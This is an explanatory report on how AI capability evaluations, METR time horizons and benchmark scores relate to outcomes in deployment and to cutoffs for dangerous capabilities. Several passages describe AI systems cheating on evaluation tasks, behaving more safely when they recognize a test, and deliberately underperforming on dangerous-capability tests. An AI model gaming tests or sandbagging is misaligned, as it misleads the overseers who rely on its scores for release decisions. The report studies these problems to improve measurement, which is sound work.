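The 3-minute figure is extrapolated from the line between the 50% and 80% points. METR's suite includes tasks that short, but the figure isn't based on a count of how often the system completed them. To show with 95% confidence that its true success rate on such tasks is at least 95%, the system would have to complete 59 of them without a failure, and 59 tasks would be a quarter of the suite. If one task in twenty had a scoring program that rejected correct answers, no system could exceed 95%. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon.

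### How much depends on the fitted curve

Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on steep slopes, which flattened every curve slightly. When METR removed it, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%. METR's note on its modelling assumptions (2026) explains that the penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong systems, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. A strong system's curve crosses 50% among the longest tasks, far from the middle of the data, so flattening the curve moves the crossing to even longer tasks.

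The same note shows how failures on easy tasks can distort the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had only improved. A logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without them, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

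The table gives Opus 4.6's horizons under several analyses in METR's note. Some of the figures follow from the percentage changes it reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve after the correction | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| One slope shared by all systems | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
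| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Private tasks only, and adjusted for errors | 5.3 hours | 1.0 hour |

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public research-engineering tasks at which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop is mainly due to the small number of long tasks.

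Errors in the human times matter because the longest recorded times are probably overestimates. METR calculates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about three of the true time, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. To estimate how much this inflates the horizon, METR added more errors of the same kind, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. It considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction in the horizon from 0% to 60%.

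METR also tested which curves best predict results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with a shared slope predicted them best, which suggests that the data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each system. The choice of slope matters more than the table shows for a company with a high target success rate. At a 95% chance of success, METR's separate-slope curve for Opus 4.6 gives a limit of about 5 minutes, while the shared slope gives about 15. With separate slopes, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon twelve times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's but a 95% horizon less than twice as long.

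METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. Its intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from 2025, points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of that year's leading systems. The current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them when it announced the suite.

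### Are longer tasks always harder?

METR's logistic curves assume that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 systems. They compared a baseline logistic model with a shared slope to two other models.

The first model replaces the straight line with a spline that never decreases. All the systems share this spline, so it describes how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. The second model gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the spline, and allows tasks from the same family to have similar difficulties. It also allows repeated attempts at the same task to have similar results, because 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, whereas about 60% would have been if the attempts were independent.

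To compare the models, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. One of their measures evaluates the horizon itself and closely resembles the loss ratio used for course placement. For a target of 80%, it adds 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. A system's best horizon is therefore the one a company would choose if it considered a failed task four times as bad as withholding a task the system could have done.

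Both new models had better average results than the baseline on all twelve combinations of measure and weighting. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference could be due to chance. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are almost identical.

The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in this range are barely harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

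Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limits of 15 minutes at 80% success and 3 minutes at 95% fall in the flat range of the curve, as do the 5 and 15 minutes calculated for Opus 4.6. Shortening a task from 15 minutes to 3 may therefore barely improve the system's chance of success, and a small change in the curve's height greatly changes the task length at which it crosses the required success rate. Within this range, a limit on task length is a weak safeguard for a company that wants a high success rate. The company would do better to sort tasks by type, or by how often earlier systems failed at them.

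### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

Ord proposed a simpler curve, with a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, calls this chance the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the success rate falls exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *h* is the system's half-life:

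chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, as would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. The model uses only one number per system, and Ord judged by eye that it fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve. The model puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, compared with 25% in METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table compares the two curves for that system.

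| | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Longest task at 90% | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task at 95% | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% | 38 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Chance of completing a 4-hour task | 19% | 6% |
| Chance of completing an 8-hour task | 11% | 0.4% |

The two curves give similar limits for useful work with a high target success rate. They differ far more on tasks much longer than the horizon, and those tasks matter when the ability is dangerous. A developer that tolerated at most a 1% chance of this system completing an eight-hour attack would restrict it under the logistic curve but release it under the constant-hazard curve.

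The exponential curve has some support outside software. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from a website of computational mathematics puzzles. After they grouped the problems by human solving time, the exponential curve fitted most systems moderately well. They also fitted METR's logistic curve and found that the best systems of April 2026 had 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours. Opus 4.6, one of the systems they tested, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Part of the gap may arise because their human times come from only the five fastest solvers of each problem. Still, a company can't assume that a horizon from software tasks applies to other work.

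Ord later changed his mind and concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curves can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose a system has a half-life of 30 minutes on half its tasks and four hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 55% on one-hour tasks and 38% on two-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, a 55% rate at one hour would imply 30% at two hours. The average therefore falls more slowly than a single constant hazard predicts, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

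Zhao proves that this ambiguity is general. When a logistic curve has an 80% horizon shorter than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve is consistent with all three, and more data of the same kind would not rule any of them out.

Repeated attempts at the same task also show how the hazard changes within it. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task with the same hazard. The curve for two successes in two attempts is therefore the single-attempt curve shifted by one doubling of task length. A smaller shift means that the hazard rises during a task, and a larger shift means that it falls.

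Zhao estimated this shift from two public releases of METR's data. No main analysis gave a 95% interval entirely above one doubling, so the data provide no evidence that the hazard falls. For all five leading systems in the older release, the interval was entirely below one doubling, which suggests a rising hazard. The evidence from the newer release is less clear, because none of its ten leading systems had an interval entirely below one doubling when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

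These results assume that attempts at a given task are independent, and that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones. They also assume that a one-hour task is like a half-hour task continued for another half hour. METR's data can't confirm this last assumption because they include no task at two different lengths.

A company can set a limit on task length using only the success rate at each length, without knowing why the system fails. The cause matters if the company wants to divide an hour-long task into four parts and check the work after each. If failures are accidents that can happen at any step, checking will catch them early and the system can redo just one part. If the system can't do some tasks at all, dividing them won't help much.

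Mixed difficulty also affects the limit directly, because the success rate on a typical 30-minute task can differ from the average over all 30-minute tasks. Zhao cites an analysis in which using one instead of the other changed the 80% horizon about tenfold. A company that delegates whatever work comes in needs the average success rate.

### Systems that outgrow the tasks

By early 2026, METR (2026) described its suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could do most of the tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR then warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian say the published series ends with this model.

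How METR scores cheating can change the result even more. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs where the system cheated. METR looks for these runs with keyword searches and language models, and human reviewers then decide how to score them.

How to score a run in which the system cheats depends on the purpose of the cutoff. A company that wants acceptable work should count the run as a failure. For a developer concerned about dangerous abilities, doing so may understate what the system can do, because it might have been able to complete the task honestly. Leaving such runs out would overstate the system's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do.

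Saturation is also less of a problem for measuring useful work than for measuring dangerous ability. Even if a system's 50% horizon is longer than any task in the suite, its 80% horizon may still be a few hours, a range where METR has more tasks. But a developer that tolerates only a 10% chance that a system completes some harmful task needs the 10% horizon, which is much longer than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 10% horizon would be about 115 hours with the shared slope and about 480 hours with METR's own curve, while the longest task in the suite takes at most 30 hours.

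### One scale for systems and tasks

Timing people on ever longer tasks is expensive. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, can instead estimate the difficulty of tasks from the systems' own results. The bookmark method of setting cutoffs uses its simplest form, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. A common version adds a second number for each task, its discrimination *a*:

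log-odds of success = *a* × (ability − difficulty)

Discrimination (*a*) measures how sharply a task separates strong systems from weak ones. If a system's ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, its chance of success is 88% when *a* is 2 but only 62% when *a* is 0.5. The analyst estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of successes and failures. The table can have gaps, so the analyst can compare two systems even if they did different tasks.

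The equation gives an ability cutoff for any task. For a 90% chance of success, a system's ability has to be 1.1 units above the task's difficulty when *a* is 2 and 4.4 units above it when *a* is 0.5. One ability cutoff therefore can't guarantee the same success rate on every task.

Units of difficulty have no meaning of their own, so in *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tied them to the time people take to do tasks. They estimated difficulties from results on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and compared them with METR's human times. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variation, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

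They then used this line to predict human times for tasks outside METR's suite. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded times. They had excluded challenges that no system solved, because those results don't show how difficult the challenges are. The method therefore can't predict human times for the hardest tasks, which matter most for dangerous ability.

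Nguyen and Fithian's second model also estimates an ability for each system. After they rescaled these abilities to match METR's published horizons, the abilities were almost identical to the horizons. METR's horizons may therefore be better measures of general ability on its tasks than of the exact task length at which each system succeeds 50% of the time.

The research organization Epoch AI applies a similar equation to whole benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. To calculate a model's expected score on a benchmark, they subtract the benchmark's difficulty from the model's capability, multiply the difference by a slope for that benchmark, and apply a logistic function. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because only differences in capability matter, they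 set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, to zero. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index uses the same method with different units.

Ho and colleagues also related capability to METR's 50% horizon:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but individual predictions can be far off. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a capability of 2.22, it gives 37 minutes instead of 59. For GPT-5, it gives about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. An error of 0.1 in capability changes the predicted horizon by about 45%.

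Two systems with equal index values can also have different chances of doing the same job. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that estimates from item response theory depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks the analyst includes. They propose rating each task from 0 upward on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, using written rules that a language model can apply. A system's ability on each scale then doesn't depend on other systems' results. A system with ability 2 on a scale will probably fail a task that demands level 4, even if its other abilities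 are high. Using these ratings, they predicted success on new kinds of task better than methods that used only the task's text.

None of these scales measures the outcome that a release decision depends on. A capability of 2.65 predicts benchmark scores, not the chance that an accountant will accept a system's invoices. To set a cutoff on Epoch's index, the invoice company would have to look up the index value of each of its sixty past systems and fit a new success curve to the accountant's verdicts. That curve would probably be flatter than the one from its own evaluation, because the index includes many abilities that invoicing doesn't require. The index would be most useful for deciding which new systems to evaluate.

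## Do AI evaluation scores predict results in use?

A company wouldn't need to collect its own outcome data if a published score already predicted those outcomes. But people who call a score predictive may mean that it predicts a system's scores on other tests, its results on realistic tasks, or its outcomes once an organization is using it. Only the third kind of prediction supports a cutoff like the one in the invoice case.

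Evidence that a score predicts results on realistic tasks, and that those results predict outcomes in use, can't replace direct evidence that the score predicts those outcomes. Suppose both correlations are 0.7. The correlation between the score and the outcomes is 0.49 if they are related only through the realistic tasks. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere between about zero and 1.

### Predicting other scores

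Links between tests are the easiest to study because developers publish the scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible combinations. To estimate the missing scores, they converted percentage scores to log-odds, gave each model and each benchmark an overall level, and added two numbers for each to describe which models do unusually well on which benchmarks. When they hid known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points.

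In a stricter test of 27 models, each model's scores were predicted using only data from models released before it and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error because the known scores were counted as predictions with no error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, only about a quarter of the twenty real predictions have errors smaller than the reported median.

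Predictions with a median error of 4.8 points are accurate enough to help a company decide which evaluations to run. In the invoice case, a system with a predicted score of 82 would have about an 85% chance of doing acceptable work if its actual score were 4.8 points lower, and about a 94% chance if it were 4.8 points higher. Half of the errors are larger than 4.8 points, so the company should still run the evaluation before it releases a system with a predicted score near the cutoff.

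The predictions also depended on how recent the data were. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the 84 models by release date and predicted the newest third, once from the oldest third and once from the middle third, with three scores known for each new model. The middle third gave better predictions. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (*p* = 0.002), but the *p*-value doesn't measure how large the difference is. If relations between tests become outdated this quickly, a company can't assume that the relation between a test and its own outcomes will last longer.

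### Benchmarks of paid work

Some benchmarks imitate paid work, which makes them look closer to outcomes in use. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined four of these "economic" benchmarks along with eight others, using a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The four include GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which an AI agent works through a computer's command line. The study covered 421 model configurations, each a model with a particular setting, such as how much effort it puts into reasoning. Of these, 96 configurations, representing 89 distinct models, had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

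Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something the others don't. The structural test used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. After adjusting the scores for release date, Zhu applied a rule fixed in advance and found only one such ability, so the economic benchmarks did not form a group of their own.

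The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven.

| Used for the prediction | Share of the variation in economic scores predicted |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors estimated from the other benchmarks | 81% |

The improvement from 77% to 81% is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The average squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) for scores scaled to a variance of 1. The two tests give different results partly because the structural test needs a much stronger pattern before it counts a second ability, especially with only 96 configurations. But the predictive result holds for linear models, which fitted best, and reverses for methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions of the other benchmarks, so the improvement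 is not evidence that economic benchmarks differ from the rest.

Both tests compare scores with other scores, so even a perfect result would not show whether GDPval scores predict how the accountant judges a system's invoices. Zhu acknowledges that performance on real professional work needs an independent assessment.

The study's findings about release dates matter more for a cutoff. The strongest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and about half of the differences between models on that factor followed their release dates. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) had found a similar pattern with size in an earlier set of models, where the dominant ability that standard methods extracted was mostly a stand-in for parameter count. *Construct validity* is how well a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure.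 Kearns predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better with a statistical model that treats size as a cause of ability and allows for measurement error in each score.

If newer systems have higher scores and also do better work, a success curve fitted across several years can exaggerate the difference in success between higher- and lower-scoring systems of the same age. Suppose each generation scores ten points higher on the invoice evaluation than the last, and its log-odds of acceptable work rise by 1, but half of that gain comes from improvements that the evaluation doesn't measure. A curve through the generation averages has a slope of 0.1 per point, but the slope within a generation is only 0.05. If this year's systems average 72 points and have a 77% chance of doing acceptable work at that score, a system that scores 82 has about an 85% chance, not the 90% that the curve predicts.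 A company choosing among current systems should therefore check the slope within each generation, although it will have fewer systems to compare.

### Results on realistic tasks

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares an automatic score with expert judgement of the same work. The score comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects that automatically tests whether an AI agent's code change solves each problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. The share they would have merged (added to the project) was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to daily.dev's summary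 of the same title. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own earlier decisions, so METR also had them review changes written by people and divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by the rate for human ones. For example, if maintainers accept 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI changes, the adjusted rate for AI is 50%. Unlike human programmers, the agents couldn't revise their work after criticism, so METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on what they can do. A company that lets agents revise their work should record whether the revised work was acceptable.

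The success curve converts a score into a chance of acceptance, so a company can set a cutoff even when the two aren't equal. But the cutoff depends on how acceptance changes as scores rise. If maintainers accept half of the passing changes whatever the agent's score, even an agent that passes every test has only a 50% chance of acceptance, and no cutoff gives 90%. A cutoff may exist if stronger agents also write cleaner code. METR found some evidence that acceptance improved more slowly than benchmark scores, but it considers this finding weaker. If the finding is correct, a company that assumed the two rise at the same rate would set its cutoff too low.

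The 296 reviews also come from only three software projects. They are good evidence of how these maintainers judge this kind of change, but weak evidence of how much acceptance differs between projects.

The mine study by Platte and colleagues shows that a test can also rank systems wrongly. They trained smartphone-locating models with 112 combinations of settings, training a separate model for each of three tests. They then measured each model's precision, the share of its location estimates that were correct, averaged over locations. Median precision was 0.99 when they drew the test cases at random from the same recordings as the training data, 0.80 with a new phone, and 0.53 with a new phone and a new person.

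Much of the difference arose because the random split put nearly identical cases into both the training and test data. Each case was a stretch of 700 measurements. In the most extreme setting, each case started one measurement after the previous one, so neighbouring cases shared 99.86% of their data. The table shows the rank correlation between the order of configurations on the random test and their order on the harder tests. A rank correlation is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

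| Configurations | Number | Correlation with new-phone ranking | Correlation with new-person ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 112 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Without those given only total field strength | 96 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Precision above 0.95 in the random test | 83 | −0.56 | −0.65 |

The weak positive relation in the top row comes entirely from 16 configurations that received too little information to work. So a test may distinguish working systems from useless ones without helping anyone choose among the working ones. In the bottom row, a higher cutoff on the random test would tend to select worse models. This may be because some inputs help a model recognize a recording but not a place. Data on the phone's tilt, for example, usually improved results in the random test but worsened them with a new phone.

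The configurations ranked similarly on the two harder tests, with a correlation of 0.89. So a test that leaves out one thing that will differ in use, such as the phone, can be informative about another, such as the person. In the retest after 34 months, precision on the locations the researchers could still reach was at least 0.39 in 95% of 299 repeated training runs. This is about sixteen times the precision of guessing, but far below 0.99. The retest was still run by the researchers and did not record whether lost people found their way out.

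### Outcomes after deployment

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but poorly in use. In one, a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had done well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients. In another, about 40% of the programs a coding assistant produced contained security weaknesses, which tests of whether the code works would not have revealed.

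Mondal and Bhardwaj chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so they show how failures happen but not how often. The cases are also all failures, and a success curve needs low and high scores from both systems that succeeded and systems that failed. Mondal and Bhardwaj claim more broadly that developers and researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes that the scores are supposed to represent. Similarly, Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only about half offered any evidence of construct validity.

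Mondal and Bhardwaj would measure how the system changes what users can achieve, including what they can do later without it. In the invoice case, a system might do acceptable work for three months while the clerks lose the skill to notice its mistakes. The accountant would then judge the system a success, even though the office had become less able to handle a failure. A company that cares about that ability has to measure it separately, because the original success curve predicts only the outcome the company recorded.

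Records from real use can mislead too. Lin and colleagues describe crash reports that American regulators require for automated vehicles. Companies differ in how much they learn about crashes, several reports may describe the same one, and the reports don't show how far the vehicles drove. Similar problems could arise with invoices. A system with 30 reported errors in 10,000 invoices has a lower error rate than one with six in 1,000, but it would look worse if only the errors were counted. If an accountant checks every invoice from one system while the other's errors are found only when a customer complains, even the rates aren't comparable.

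Some operators have more complete records. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles by the taxi company Waymo with estimates for human drivers. The study included the mileage that the crash reports lack, but the comparison still depends on matching the roads and conditions. Because the most serious crashes are rare, detecting a difference in them can take hundreds of millions of miles. A success curve for AI systems would need comparable outcomes from many systems and each system's score from before anyone used it.

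### Changes in what a score means

A curve fitted to such records can still predict poorly for the next system, because AI systems can get the same score for different reasons. The table lists five changes that are specific to AI or especially common with it.

| Change | Kind of shift | Evidence that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | conditional | results on reworded or new questions |
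| Training aimed at the test | conditional | results on new tests of the same and other skills |
| Different tools, prompts or settings | conditional, if the old score stays on record | a repeat of the evaluation under working conditions |
| New model family | covariate if only the mix of scores changes, otherwise conditional | predictions for a family left out of the data |
| Recognition of a test | conditional | results on tests that are easier or harder to recognize |

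When test questions appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score rises more than its ability. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) took 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test, and replaced the names of key subjects with descriptions. The average accuracy of six older models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Two models lost almost 15 points, while GPT-4o lost none.

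These figures are rough. GPT-4o wrote the new questions, which may have favoured it, and the replacements may simply have been harder to understand. One model scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a scoring error is likely. The published averages by subject also show a larger drop of 11.5 points. Still, the experiment suggests that models differ considerably in their sensitivity to wording, and this difference matters more for a cutoff than the average drop does.

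If contamination had raised the scores of all sixty invoice systems and the next one by seven points, the cutoff of 82 would still be correct, because the company fitted its curve to the inflated scores. The cutoff is no longer correct if the new system's score is inflated by a different amount. If the earlier scores weren't inflated but the new system's score of 82 includes 15 extra points, its chance of acceptable work is about 67%, the same as for a system scoring 67.

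Fresh questions give better evidence. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate private tests every six months from newly published research papers. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps or choose the next passage. They compare its public and private scores in the same field:

relative gap = 2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

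A model that scores 80% on the public test and 50% on the private one has a gap of 0.46, which is the difference between the scores divided by their average. The gap alone doesn't measure contamination, because the private test may be harder. Another model that scores 80% and 65% on the same two tests has a gap of 0.21, which suggests that less of its public score comes from familiarity with the test. Gaps are comparable only between models that take the same pair of tests.

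Liang and colleagues also look for training aimed at particular tests by measuring how much a model's results vary between private tests in different fields. A developer that concentrates on the fields benchmarks cover may produce a model that does well in those fields and poorly in others. The model's ability in the tested fields can be real, so new questions of the same kind won't reveal its weakness in others. The score is misleading when a company treats it as a sign of other skills, such as spotting fraudulent invoices. Uneven results can also have an innocent cause, such as the developer wanting a specialized model.

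Different tools and prompts cause errors that more questions can't remove. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, contrast AI systems with the usual theory of human testing, in which a score is the person's true ability plus random error. For an AI system, they add terms that are not random:

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

A percentage score from 1,000 questions has a standard error of at most about 1.6 points, and more questions would reduce it. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that changing the *harness*, the software that runs the evaluation, can move a benchmark score by more than five points. Adding questions does not reduce that effect. Averaging over several wordings and harnesses helps if they resemble those in use. A company that has already chosen its tools can instead repeat the evaluation with them.

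A new model family may score higher than any past system, which is covariate shift if the old curve still holds at those scores. It may also have strengths that the old families lacked, which changes the curve itself. Similarity between models seems to matter more than whether they share a developer. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid the models most similar to the one they were predicting, their prediction errors increased. Hiding all the other models from the same developer made no clear difference. A company that tests its curve by leaving out one family at a time should therefore group systems by similarity of results as well as by developer.

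A system that recognizes a test may behave differently in the test than in use. Suppose a system carries out a harmful request 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 80% of test requests and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, its harm rate is 2.8% in the test and about 9.6% in use. Adding more test requests of the same kind would only make the 2.8% estimate more precise.

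An evaluator could make the requests look more like real ones. If the system then recognized only 40% of them, the harm rate would rise to 6.4%. A straight line through the two results, extended to 5% recognition, gives the correct 9.6%. For this to work, the evaluator must be able to tell which tests the system recognized, and the requests must differ in nothing else. Both conditions are hard to meet, since the most obviously harmful requests may also be the easiest to recognize.

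Contamination usually makes a system look more able than it is, and overestimating ability is the more harmful error when the score measures useful work. If a system recognized a test of dangerous ability and did worse on purpose, its score would be too low, and the developer might release it because it scored below the cutoff.

### Ten thousand results from ten models

Evaluations of AI systems produce huge numbers of results, but usually from few models. Suppose ten models all score near 82 on the same evaluation, and each then does 1,000 tasks in actual use. Their true success rates average 80% and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because models with the same score still differ. The standard error of the average success rate depends mainly on the number of models:

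standard error = √(variance between models / number of models + variance from tasks / number of results)

| Data | Results | Standard error of the average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models, 100 tasks each | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| 10 models, 1,000 tasks each | 10,000 | 3.2 points |
| 20 models, 100 tasks each | 2,000 | 2.4 points |

Adding ten models makes the estimated success rate much more precise, but adding 9,000 tasks barely does. An analyst who treated all 10,000 results as independent would get a standard error of 0.4 points, and the estimate would falsely appear almost exact.

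The next model's rate is even less certain than the average rate across models. With data from ten models, the 95% prediction interval for another model with the same score is 80% plus or minus about 24 points, capped at 100%. The effective sample size for this prediction is roughly ten.

Shared ancestry further reduces the effective number of independent cases. If the ten models came from two families of five, and family accounted for half of the variance between models, the standard error would rise to 5.5 points and the ten models would provide about as much information as three unrelated ones. Versions of a model that differ only in their settings add still less. In Zhu's data, combining each model's configurations raised the strongest factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 90.2%, so the choice of what to count as a separate case affected even the description of what the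 benchmarks measure.

Developers replace models quickly, so data from older systems may become less relevant while a company waits to collect more. The invoice company needs three months to record each outcome. If it tries ten systems a year, it will take six years to collect sixty, and the oldest may no longer be in use or have much in common with the newest. Using only the last two years of data would make the sample more like the systems the company will buy, but it would leave only twenty systems and increase the standard error of the 90% cutoff from about 6 points to more than 10.

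### A cutoff for one system or family

A thousand tasks are far more informative if the company only wants to predict how the same model will do on more tasks like them. Suppose one coding agent has done 25 tasks for each of 40 customers and succeeded at 90% of them. If results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 tasks count as about 290 independent ones, and the standard error of the average success rate is less than two percentage points. That is precise enough to decide whether the agent meets a target such as 85% across similar customers.

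The company can also set a cutoff for tasks instead of systems. An engineer could rate each task's difficulty from 0 to 100 before the work starts, and the company could later record whether the customer accepted the result. If the log-odds of acceptance are 5 − 0.07 × difficulty, the chance of acceptance is 90% at a difficulty of 40. The agent could then work alone on tasks rated 40 or lower. This resembles a limit based on a time horizon, but it uses outcomes from the job itself, so the decision no longer depends on the agent's benchmark scores or on other models.

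Such a cutoff depends on a steady supply of similar tasks. Even then, success rates can differ between customers, and a correlation of 0.1 implies a standard deviation of about nine points around the 90% average. The company also needs outcomes from some difficult tasks. If it gave the agent only easy ones, or if engineers took over tasks that looked likely to fail, selective labels would make the curve too optimistic.

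Using one cutoff for a whole model family requires evidence that its versions share the same curve. Ho and colleagues found that models from one developer tend to have similar strengths, which supports this approach, but the developer had only a weak effect in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, so the assumption needs checking. The company could fit a curve to three earlier versions of its agent, predict the outcomes of the fourth, and compare the predictions with results from a pilot before relying on the old cutoff. If the developer changes the model without telling its customers, the company may keep applying the old curve to what is effectively a new system, so it needs to record the exact version with each outcome.

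## How are cutoffs for dangerous capabilities set today?

Developers set cutoffs for dangerous abilities mainly by comparison and expert judgement, because nobody has a record of which past AI systems helped someone cause a disaster. An accountant could produce comparable data for sixty invoice systems by judging their work. Developers describe their cutoffs in safety frameworks, which are company policies on the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of ability.

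### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert this to one such failure in 114,155 aircraft-years.

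A capability threshold is instead defined by an ability, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. It doesn't include an estimate of how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill.

Most frameworks use capability thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, explains why. Aviation regulators have accident data and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers have little such history, expect new kinds of failure, and find it hard to model how a system will interact with society. They can measure a capability with an evaluation more easily than they can estimate a risk. The computing power used to train a model is even easier to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum recommends using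 it only as a first filter.

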